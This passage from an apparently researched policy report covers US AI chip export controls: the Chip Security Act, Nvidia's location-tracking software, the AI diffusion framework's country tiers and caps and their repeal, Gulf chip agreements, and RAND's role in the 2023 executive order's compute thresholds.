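The Secretary could therefore carry out the law without any change to the chips. A large American cloud company might only have to certify that all its overseas chips were accounted for, while a small reseller in Southeast Asia might have to answer signals from a server. This flexibility makes the bill easier to implement and more likely to pass, but the bill's effect depends almost entirely on which method the Commerce Department picks.

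Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman compares this to nuclear inspections, where notice gives a country time to move things off site. The comparison is imperfect because an export inspector is looking for missing chips, not hidden ones, but notice would still help a dishonest owner, who could bring chips back for the day or fill the racks with convincing replacements. Rehman also complains that the deadlines are too long, and suspects that industry pressure lengthened them after May 2025.

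The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. *Chip Security Act*, wtfvote.us' copy of the bill's record, gives the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote that day. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, which made the bill seem more urgent.

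Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A June 2026 amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), starts with an assessment in which the Commerce Department would identify possible mechanisms, consult the public and develop incentives for the industry to adopt them. The department would look for ways to detect illegal access to a chip as well as diversion. Location checks cannot detect illegal access, so the amendment leaves room for more intrusive mechanisms.

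By mid-July the managers of the Senate's defence bill planned to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval the bills needed, and that congressional leaders might release the defence package within days.

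As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act had not become law, but it had a good chance of doing so by the end of the year. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline, the requirement might not apply to exporters until late 2027.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

For most of this period, the chip industry said publicly that the technology was not ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, in technical discussions, that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's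 request for confirmation.

Nvidia's products support the claim, though Foster sponsors the bill and has a reason to remember the conversation that way. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had developed technology that could meet some of the bill's requirements, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Earlier in 2025, rebuilding.tech had argued that timing checks could start with little delay because advanced chips already had the necessary functions.

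On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software judges location from communication delays, which is the timing principle, and from data about the servers. Nvidia also appointed a head of compliance who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

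The software is free, and Nvidia says it monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It also said it would keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips were still there.

The announcement came three days before Huang appeared in front of Scott's committee, while Congress was investigating Nvidia's business dealings in Southeast Asia. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang told the senators people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the controls. Nvidia had an obvious interest in showing that it was acting voluntarily. But now that it has told its customers to install tracking software, it can no longer argue very convincingly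 that tracking is infeasible.

Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval for chips. He also worried that new US rules were "vilifying an entire region". If the Commerce Department treated tracked chips more favourably, its policy would resemble the conditional export licensing that researchers had been proposing since 2023.

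### The dispute over backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia's best-known objection to government-mandated controls is about security, not feasibility. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post called "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets somebody else turn it off. Reber argued that a permanent control of this kind would be a weakness that owners could not remove and hackers or hostile governments would try to exploit. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, so the company was also trying to reassure Chinese customers.

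The Semiconductor Industry Association argues against the bill much as it argued to BIS in 2024, saying that such features could make foreign buyers distrust American chips. Those buyers may not care whether a feature is a location check or a kill switch if it exists because the US government asked for it.

Supporters of the bill describe it as a way to locate chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, said any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing its destination country. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, presents the bill as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, signed a letter in favour and called better verification a win for both American security and industry. GeoComply would probably gain business from the law, while Nvidia would bear some of its costs.

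The bill's text mostly favours the supporters. Audits, certificates and signals from a landmark server produce information but don't let the government turn off a chip or read a customer's data. A location check doesn't need a hidden function either. The owner can install the software, inspect it and switch it off. The owner cannot fake a nearby location, because the signature depends on a key inside the chip, and an owner's refusal to respond is itself a reason to investigate. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is open source, so customers can examine what it does.

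Reber's objection applies much better to offline licensing, because that mechanism is a kill switch by design. At least one of the bill's sponsors favours it. Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, called for time-limited licences as well as circuits that prove a chip's location. The bill would not require such licences, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce choose "other mechanisms", and the June 2026 amendment would have the department study more of them. Nvidia therefore has some reason to worry about what might follow the bill, even though its objection to location checks themselves is weak.

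Location verification also creates ordinary security risks. Any software that responds to outside signals gives attackers another target, and a list of where a country keeps its AI chips would interest foreign spies. Keeping the software small and away from customers' data can reduce these risks. A regulator could also limit who sees the list, but foreign customers would have to trust the regulator to do so.

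### Where the policy came from

RAND helped establish the general idea that chips could enforce or verify rules. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, cites both the RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues and the January 2024 CNAS report for this idea. But the RAND paper focused on offline licensing and the fixed set. The idea of timing signals to verify location owes more to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. On location, the call relies on Asher Brass, who wrote a 2024 IAPS report on location verification with Onni Aarne.

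CNAS did more of the direct advocacy. Its December 2024 report, which called for conditional export licensing, also named the government agencies that could fund research on HEMs. The June 2026 amendment also combines a study of mechanisms with incentives for industry, but that does not prove its drafters used the report.

Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act four weeks before RAND published its account of the workshop, so that account cannot have inspired the bill. People who attended the workshop in 2024 may have talked to congressional staff, but there appears to be no public record that they did.

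A conference in Washington on 31 May and 1 June 2025 provides a documented connection. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* (2025) lists RAND and CNAS among the organisations that worked on it with FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and says that the programme covered HEMs and export controls. FAR.AI also published Foster's talk about location-proving circuits, dated 31 May. RAND therefore helped to organise the conference where Foster probably gave the talk, but the bill had been introduced two weeks earlier.

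## The AI diffusion framework of January 2025, RAND's analysis of it and its repeal

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the AI diffusion framework, which tried to control how many AI chips each country could have without requiring changes to the chips. It required licences for exports to every country, exempted companies in closely allied countries, and set limits for most other countries. Lennart Heim explained the rule for RAND a day after its release and broadly supported it. The Trump administration dropped the framework four months later, two days before exporters had to comply.

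Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, saw the framework as a substitute for hardware mechanisms. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a podcast discussion with Heim and others, he recalled that BIS had asked industry for on-chip ideas in October 2023 and received a lukewarm response. He thought that without a location-reporting mechanism on the chips, the government could only track them through a licensing scheme of this kind, though he was less sure that the Commerce Department could run one.

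### Three groups of countries

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the most powerful data-centre chips (3A090.a), or computers containing them, to any country. Earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips away from countries such as China. BIS now also wanted to limit the large clusters that developers use to train the most advanced models, wherever they were built.

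Commentators soon called the rule's three groups of countries tiers:

- **First tier:** the United States and 18 partners, namely Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Their companies could buy chips without a licence after certifying that they would follow certain conditions.
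- **Second tier:** most of the world, including Brazil, India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland. These countries could have chips within limits.
- **Third tier:** China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. BIS kept its existing presumption of denial.

BIS considered where a buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent company were, as well as the buyer's own location. A Chinese company's data centre in Germany counted as Chinese, and a Polish company could not use the first-tier exception for a site in Berlin. Ten members of the European Union were in the first tier and 17 in the second, so the rule treated companies within the EU's single market differently.

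BIS's criteria for the first tier were that a country's government had measures against diversion and that its companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. BIS did not explain in the rule how each country met or failed these criteria, and Heim said he could not say how BIS had chosen the countries in the second tier.

### The cap on each second-tier country

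BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP). The main one was 790 million TPP for each second-tier country over the three years from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap works out as:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The law firm Perkins Coie also puts the cap at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The cap applied to the total stock built up since the start of 2025 and did not renew each year. Older chips did not count, and a chip that failed or left the country stopped counting. Because the cap was set in TPP, it allowed fewer chips as they got faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 22,000 of them would have used up the cap.

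There were other limits for smaller and larger buyers:

| Route into a second-tier country | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap after government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
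| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

All of these come out close to round numbers of H100s, which suggests that BIS started from counts of that chip and converted them.

### One company's choices

A hypothetical Polish-owned company runs a data centre in Warsaw and wants to rent AI chips to local businesses. It begins with 1,500 H100s, or 23.7 million TPP, which is under the low-volume limit, so it needs no licence. It has to buy directly from the exporter, not from a distributor, and certify that it will stay within the limit for the year. The exporter passes the certificate to BIS.

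BIS could be relaxed about such orders because 1,700 H100s, running at 40% of their theoretical speed, would need nearly five years for a training run of 10^26 operations. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. A smuggler might still have tried to get around the limit by using several seemingly unrelated shell companies.

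The Warsaw company then wants another 20,000 H100s, which total 316 million TPP, so it needs a licence. BIS would presume approval while there was room under Poland's cap, but this one order would take up 40% of it. The company has to produce a firm purchase order, and the chips normally have to ship within a year, which makes it harder for anyone to reserve part of the cap without using it. If competitors had already taken 35,000 H100s' worth of the cap, only 15,000 would remain and BIS would refuse the rest of the order. If the Polish government assured Washington that it would protect the chips, BIS could raise the cap by up to 100%.

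For anything much larger, the company could apply to become a national validated end user. Its chips would no longer count towards Poland's cap, and other validated companies in Poland would have their own allowances. But the authorisation would cover only Poland, so the company would have to apply again to open a site in Kenya. BIS described the move from licences under the cap to national validated status in its answers to exporters' questions.

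To meet the security conditions, the company would have to follow the standards the US government sets for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and have an outside assessor check its compliance every year. It would also have to count its chips for BIS twice a year, vet staff for ties to Chinese government bodies, and use guards or intrusion sensors around the clock. Its server rooms could not have windows. Poland would also need an arrangement with the US government, and the company could lose its status if either side withdrew. Some of the conditions on protecting model weights drew on RAND research.

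BIS meant the national allowances to stay about 12 months behind the clusters that the most advanced models would need, but its schedule probably raised them too slowly to keep the gap that small. By June 2025 xAI's Colossus cluster already had 230,000 chips, all at least as fast as an H100, whereas a national validated end user could have had only about 170,000 H100s a year later.

The ordinary country cap of 50,000 H100s would have allowed a training run of 10^26 operations, the compute threshold that BIS used for dangerous models. If one owner had put all the chips in a single cluster, that cluster could have completed the run in about two months at 40% of full speed. The cap would still have limited a country's ability to keep up with the largest developers.

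### What an American cloud company could do

An American competitor of the Warsaw company had an easier route, because companies headquartered in the first tier could apply to become universal validated end users. This single authorisation would let them build data centres anywhere outside the third tier, though they still had to tell BIS about new sites in advance and meet the security conditions. Heim pointed out on the ChinaTalk podcast that Microsoft had previously needed a licence for every shipment to the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

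In exchange, these companies could put no more than 25% of their AI compute outside the first tier, and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. A US company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US company with the equivalent of a million H100s therefore had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and could put at most 250,000 across the second tier and at most 70,000 in a single second-tier country such as Poland.

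Seventy thousand is more than Poland's ordinary cap, so a single large American company could have built more in the country than all the buyers who went through normal licensing. A company at the 25% limit would also have had to install three chips in the first tier for each one it added outside it.

SemiAnalysis judged that validated status would mainly suit the big US cloud companies. Its founder Dylan Patel, who took part in the ChinaTalk discussion, expected companies with universal status to "benefit massively". Goodrich similarly said that large cloud companies already had the lawyers and security certificates, while a small provider in Nepal might never get through the application. This didn't trouble him much, because he doubted that some planned national AI projects had enough customers to justify them.

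### The control on model weights

The framework also covered model weights, which no previous AI export control had done. A company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS reasoned that controlling chips would achieve little if somebody could steal a finished model and copy it. It used training compute as a rough measure of what a model could do, and said it would consider better measures if researchers found them.

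If an American developer trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, customers in Poland could use it over the internet without restriction. The developer could also store the weights in an American-owned data centre in Warsaw that met the security conditions. It would need a licence to give the weights to a Polish company, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. If the Polish company trained such a model itself in Poland using American chips, the weights would still come under US jurisdiction.

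The control exempted published weights because BIS judged that the benefits of open models still outweighed the risks. Developers could also do a limited amount of further training on an open model before the result came under the control. BIS exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one as well, since there would be little reason to steal it. The control was therefore strictest on developers whose models were far ahead of the best open one, and it would have covered almost nothing if an open model had caught up with the best closed models.

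Heim said the control on model weights was mainly about future systems. He estimated that a training run above the threshold would use at least $100 million of compute, and that the hardware would probably cost $1 billion.

### Heim's case for using compute as leverage

RAND published *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025) on 14 January as one of its Expert Insights papers. Heim said soon afterwards that he had worked late into the night on it and had taken particular care over the figures, since those were what people would share. The paper was mainly useful as a guide to a very complicated rule, and nobody could yet have had evidence of how the rule would work.

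Heim mainly argued that compute gave the United States leverage over how AI spread. Countries wanted chips, American companies designed nearly all the leading ones, and the machines needed to make them came from the United States and its partners. Washington could therefore attach conditions to access. He also argued that the framework positioned first-tier compute providers to lead worldwide. If an American company built a data centre in Warsaw, Polish users would get the benefits of AI while the chips stayed with an owner that had agreed to US security terms.

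Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes the same mechanism less favourably, calling it highly interventionist. By restricting exports everywhere and then offering exemptions, BIS gained the power to make data-centre companies track their chips, report on them and limit Chinese equipment in their supply chains. The two accounts differ mainly on whether Washington should want that much power.

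Heim developed the argument in a Lawfare podcast recorded on 15 January, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025). The speakers discussed two weaknesses in the earlier controls. Chips could be smuggled into China through neighbouring countries, and Chinese companies could remotely use chips that stayed in those countries. Heim thought BIS needed to look more closely at who ended up using data centres outside China.

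He also thought published terms were better than private bargaining. Since October 2023 companies had needed licences to export AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and the government had negotiated the conditions in private. The best-known case involved Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Under the framework, any company could read what it had to do to qualify. Egan, then a senior fellow at CNAS, agreed, and compared the old approach to the US government's secretive screening of foreign investments.

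Heim was less consistent on remote access. He told Lawfare that the framework went a long way towards solving the problem of China's access to compute, but according to the ChinaTalk transcript, he said that the rule did not cover remote use. The rule did cover some remote use. A validated cloud company needed BIS's permission to train a model above the 10^26 threshold for a customer from outside the first tier, but the conditions expressly allowed it to rent out chips for running finished models. This left a sizeable gap, because according to Patel, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was already among the largest customers of several American clouds.

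Heim took most seriously the risk that China would supply the countries the United States restricted. He said that BIS had to balance control and promotion, and that somebody should check after six months, after a year and then every year whether the balance was still right. He told ChinaTalk that export control is "a blunt tool" and warned that a fixed performance threshold would catch more products as ordinary chips improved and more software came to include AI. An Apple desktop processor, for example, might eventually exceed it.

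### Objections and replies

Many governments disliked being in the second tier. The European Commission complained that the framework divided its single market, and several NATO members were in the same tier as countries with far weaker ties to Washington. SemiAnalysis noted that the tier included both Singapore, which the United States allows to buy F-35 fighters, and Yemen, from which rebels were firing on American ships. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* pointed out that every country in the tier received the same allocation, regardless of size. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Iceland, with about 400,000.

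Harithas (2025), an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned in February that second-tier countries might form a bloc and pursue a "Third Way" rather than choose between the American and Chinese camps. The Diplomat (2025) published a more pessimistic assessment, that the rule would probably fail and might achieve the opposite of what BIS intended.

Egan conceded that the framework damaged trust in the United States as a supplier, but argued that countries often talk about reducing their dependence on a foreign supply chain and rarely pay to do it. She said the United States and its partners had spent eight or nine years discussing China's hold on critical minerals with little progress, and that advanced chips would be even harder to replace. Her argument is reasonable for chips over a few years, but it does not do much to address the wider damage. Egan expected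 the loss of trust to affect other American technology more than AI chips.

The possible opening for Chinese suppliers drew the most attention. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, predicted that the rule might end American dominance in AI. Heim answered that China had little to offer. He estimated that the Ascend 910B, the best chip Huawei had on the market, was at least four years behind Nvidia and had worse software, and he doubted that Huawei could make enough chips to export many. He had found only two models trained on Ascend chips in a database of about 800 AI models compiled by the research group Epoch. His RAND colleague Konstantin Pilz had looked at data centres around the world and found few with Chinese chips.

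Heim's evidence was good on the existing market but weaker on how the market would respond. Epoch knew the hardware for only about 250 of those models, and data on which chips were used to train models does not measure exports. More importantly, nearly every country not aligned with China had been able to buy Nvidia chips freely or with a licence, so they had no reason to accept a worse Chinese product. The critics worried about what those countries would do once they could not get as many Nvidia chips as they wanted, and Heim said this would need watching.

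Nvidia and Oracle objected publicly and strongly. At Heim's rough price of $30,000 a chip, 50,000 H100s would cost $1.5 billion, far more than most second-tier countries were likely to spend in three years. The cap mattered in a few places with large plans, such as Malaysia, where Patel estimated that companies had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought that Nvidia would lose some sales because Western data centres did not have enough space for all the chips that could not go elsewhere.

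Heim and Goodrich suspected that some of the complaints were tactical. Goodrich suggested watching what companies told their shareholders, since firms had publicly called earlier controls catastrophic and then reported no effect to investors. Heim wondered whether companies were protesting so loudly because a new administration might be persuaded to drop the rule. Neither estimated the sales at stake.

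Even the rule's supporters worried about its complexity. BIS would have had to keep a running total of licensed chips for well over 100 countries, assess validated end users and inspect data centres. The agency expected only about 800 additional submissions, but each might take a lot of work. In April 2025 CNAS (2025) endorsed the framework's security aims, acknowledged partners' concern, and urged the government to match any revision to its enforcement capacity. It also warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. On complexity, Heim replied that universal status would reduce the number of licences, which was plausible for Microsoft but not for the company in Warsaw.

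The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the framework's aim as well as its method. In its comment to BIS, it argued that spreading American models was a source of strength, because developers need data from users worldwide to improve their products. The framework did not restrict access to models over the internet, so developers would still have received most of that data. Cato's argument was stronger for foreign companies that wanted to run a leading closed model on their own computers, because BIS would have refused them the weights by default.

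Support for some kind of framework was bipartisan. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Trump Must Protect American AI From China* called for a better diffusion rule, saying Biden's needed substantial changes. Rhodium said the framework's goals fit well with Trump's "America First" priorities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the framework as a compromise between selling American technology widely and keeping the most capable systems under the physical control of the United States and its closest allies.

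### The repeal and the rule's legal status

BIS had given exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Early that month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the new administration intended to repeal it and replace it with something simpler, though it had apparently not made a final decision. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced the repeal.

The department gave two main reasons for the repeal, saying that the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome new requirements and would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Both had been common complaints since January. The department did not dispute that chips were reaching China, and it promised to keep the technology away from adversaries by other means.

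BIS issued three pieces of guidance on the same day:

- It warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach US export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to design or make them. BIS first said that using the chips anywhere in the world was a violation, then softened the wording.
- It warned that companies might need a licence to supply chips or cloud computing for training AI models if they knew that the models would serve Chinese military-intelligence or weapons programmes.
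- It listed warning signs of diversion and suggested checks that sellers could make on new data-centre customers.

The guidance dealt with some of the same dangers as the framework, but it relied on sellers to notice that something was wrong. The framework would have limited the number of chips in Malaysia whether or not anyone suspected a particular buyer. The warning about Ascend chips suggests that officials took the prospect of Chinese exports seriously, even though Heim had found very few.

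BIS repealed the rule in practice by deciding not to enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule, said it would publish a formal notice of rescission in the Federal Register, and promised a replacement. BIS had already abandoned the rule when the comment period closed, by which time it had received 67 public comments (BIS, 2025).

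More than a year later, on 7 August 2026, the government's online copy of the regulations, eCFR, still contained the framework's licence exception for first-tier countries, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*. The policy tracker AGORA lists BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* as defunct, which is true in practice, though the text remains in the regulations. Exporters in 2026 could ignore the country caps only because BIS had said that it would not enforce them. Congress had not repealed the rule, and no court had struck it down.

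In practice, exporters went back to following the October 2023 licensing rules. They still needed licences for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but not for India, Poland or Malaysia unless the buyer had a parent company in China or another embargoed country.

### The chip agreements with Gulf states

President Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the repeal and went on to the UAE that week. Both countries had large AI plans and plenty of money, and the framework would have capped the number of chips they could buy. In Riyadh, Nvidia announced that it would supply Humain, a new AI company owned by the Saudi state, beginning with 18,000 of its latest chips. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus, which G42 would build and American companies would help run.

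According to press reports at the time, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. Even if each chip had been no faster than an H100, one year's supply would have been ten times the country's ordinary cap for 2025 to 2027. The framework could have allowed some of these imports through validated end users, but its 7% limit would have required a US company to have a very large stock of chips elsewhere before installing hundreds of thousands in the UAE.

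The first large approvals for the Gulf companies themselves took longer and were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A GB300 has well over twice the TPP of an H100, so each company's allowance was bigger than the framework's ordinary cap for its whole country, but still within the limit for a national validated end user by the end of 2026. The department made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, which the framework had also included.

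CNAS (2025) recommended in July that the United States continue working with both countries on secure data centres, but with safeguards to ensure that neither overtook it in compute. The framework had provided such a safeguard through numerical limits that anyone could check, whereas the agreements left the limit to the department's future approvals.

### Heim's expectations after the repeal

The caps and the control on model weights were never tested, because companies never had to comply with them. Nobody learned whether universal status would have sped up building abroad, whether twice-yearly chip counts would have exposed diversion, or whether BIS could have kept track of so many allocations. In July 2025, CustomsMobile's *Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries* (2025), a copy of the regulations, still had an empty list for countries that had earned a higher cap.

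Heim's prediction that most countries would pick American chips over Chinese ones was partly tested when the Gulf states, which had good relations with Beijing and could afford to buy from anyone, chose Nvidia. Their choice supports his view that Huawei was weak in 2025. It does not show that they would have accepted the framework's limits, because Washington offered them chips on much more generous terms. Heim's critics had feared what would happen when countries could not get enough American chips, but because of the repeal, the Gulf states did not face that shortage.

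His argument for published terms held up better. Within days of the repeal, the United States was again negotiating separately with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and outsiders had to piece together the terms from announcements and leaks. Companies in other countries could not tell what they would have to offer for similar treatment. Some governments may well have preferred separate negotiations, since a rich country with good access to the White House could get far more than 50,000 chips. The company in Warsaw was better off too, because it no longer needed a licence.

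Egan had expected the framework to shape the debate even if the new administration disliked it. She argued that anyone who objected would have to propose an alternative, and that the administration could use the rule as a starting point. Instead, the administration abandoned the rule without a replacement ready. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the idea might return anyway. Smuggling had moved to Southeast Asia after the 2023 controls on the Middle East and Central Asia, and if Washington restricted one new group of countries, it would probably move again, perhaps to India or Latin America. Carnegie suggested that officials who tired of chasing it might return to strict controls on embargoed countries, looser ones on a broad middle group, and few or none on close allies.

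## What can be shown of RAND's influence on Commerce Department rules

RAND's clearest influence on the Commerce Department came through the White House. RAND researchers helped with the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later used the order's compute threshold in a proposed rule. There is weaker evidence that RAND influenced the security conditions in the AI diffusion framework. If RAND influenced the 2024 proposal on identifying cloud customers, it probably did so through the same order, but there is no public record of that influence.

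### What would count as evidence

Agencies rarely explain where they got an idea. Evidence that research shaped a rule can take several forms, listed here from strongest to weakest:

1. The rule cites the research. Officials then knew the work and were willing to rely on it in public, although an agency may also cite a study to support a decision it has already made.
2. Officials say they used the research, or the researchers' employer confirms that they helped. Either side may exaggerate its part or play it down.
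3. The researchers filed a comment on the rule or testified to Congress. Officials could have heard the argument, but they may have ignored it.
4. People moved between the research organisation and the government. The researchers probably knew whom to call, but that does not reveal what they said or whether anyone listened.
5. The rule resembles the research. Several groups often propose the same measure at about the same time, and all of them may have taken it from somebody else.

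A Commerce Department rule is better evidence of RAND's influence when it matches the details of an earlier RAND proposal, such as a numerical threshold, especially if few other people would have picked that number. Similarity on a general idea, such as having a rule about large training runs, proves little.

### The compute threshold in the 2023 executive order

Section 4.2 of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Until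 the department set its own criteria, these requirements applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had asked Congress for something very similar. He testified at least three times between March and June 2023, beginning with *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023). In April, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he urged the government to make companies report large clusters, training runs and models. He suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order relied on the same law. In June, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold for training runs.

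Six weeks before Biden signed the order, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, used that figure again in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He proposed that developers should have to protect models above that threshold from theft and submit them to an independent assessment.

| | Matheny, April 2023 | Matheny, June 2023 | Alstott, September 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
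|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 10^27 bit operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Computing cluster | 1,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 10^20 operations per second |
| Model size | 100 billion weights | 100 billion weights | no figure | at least tens of billions of weights |

The April figure for training runs is closer to the others than it looks if Matheny was multiplying each operation by its bit length, as the government does for total processing performance (TPP). By that method, 10^26 operations on 16-bit numbers come to 1.6 × 10^27 bit operations.

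The match on training runs is good evidence that the order's drafters and RAND's witnesses were working from the same idea, but it does not prove that the drafters got the number from RAND. Alstott described 10^26 as several times larger than any previous AI system, so anyone who wanted a round number just above existing models might have chosen it.

The thresholds for clusters are very different. An owner would need about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, or half as many at 8 bits. At 40% of full speed, that 101,000-chip cluster could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Alstott's 10,000 chips would need about ten months if they were H100s, and Matheny's 1,000 would need eight years. The order therefore exempted most of the clusters that RAND's witnesses had wanted companies to report. It also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models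 trained mainly on biological sequence data, which Matheny and Alstott had not suggested in their testimony from April to September.

In his April testimony, Matheny called for strict export controls on chips, with licences for harmless uses of chips that could be slowed down remotely. Six months later, BIS asked the public for technical solutions that might justify an exemption. This is another parallel, but nothing public connects the request to his testimony.

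### RAND's help with the order

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had also played a part in drafting the order. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the main findings in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to Cruz, Politico found that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting requirements. Cruz also wrote that a RAND spokesperson had described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

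In 2025 another RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but confirmed that RAND researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, 2025). Matheny may well have stayed out of the drafting, but he had publicly recommended the order's best-known number four months before Biden signed it.

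RAND has confirmed that its staff contributed to the order, but the extent of their contribution is disputed. Without the drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether RAND supplied the wording of section 4.2, commented on someone else's wording, or persuaded the White House to adopt the 10^26 threshold.

Cruz claimed that the order captured all six of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony, which overstates the match:

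- Alstott wanted the government to require good security from developers of the largest models. Under the order, they only had to report what security they had.
- He wanted an independent assessment of each such model, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, with the possibility of holding back an unsafe model. Section 4.2 gave nobody that power.
- He wanted a safe harbour in which companies could share safety problems. Section 4.2 did not create one.
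- He wanted know-your-customer checks on anyone doing a very large computation. The order called for reports from cloud companies only when the customer was foreign.
- His two recommendations on synthetic DNA came closest to the order, which called for screening of both sequences and customers. But the order worked mainly through conditions on federal research funding, while Alstott wanted to put the duty on the suppliers.

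### The charge of undue influence

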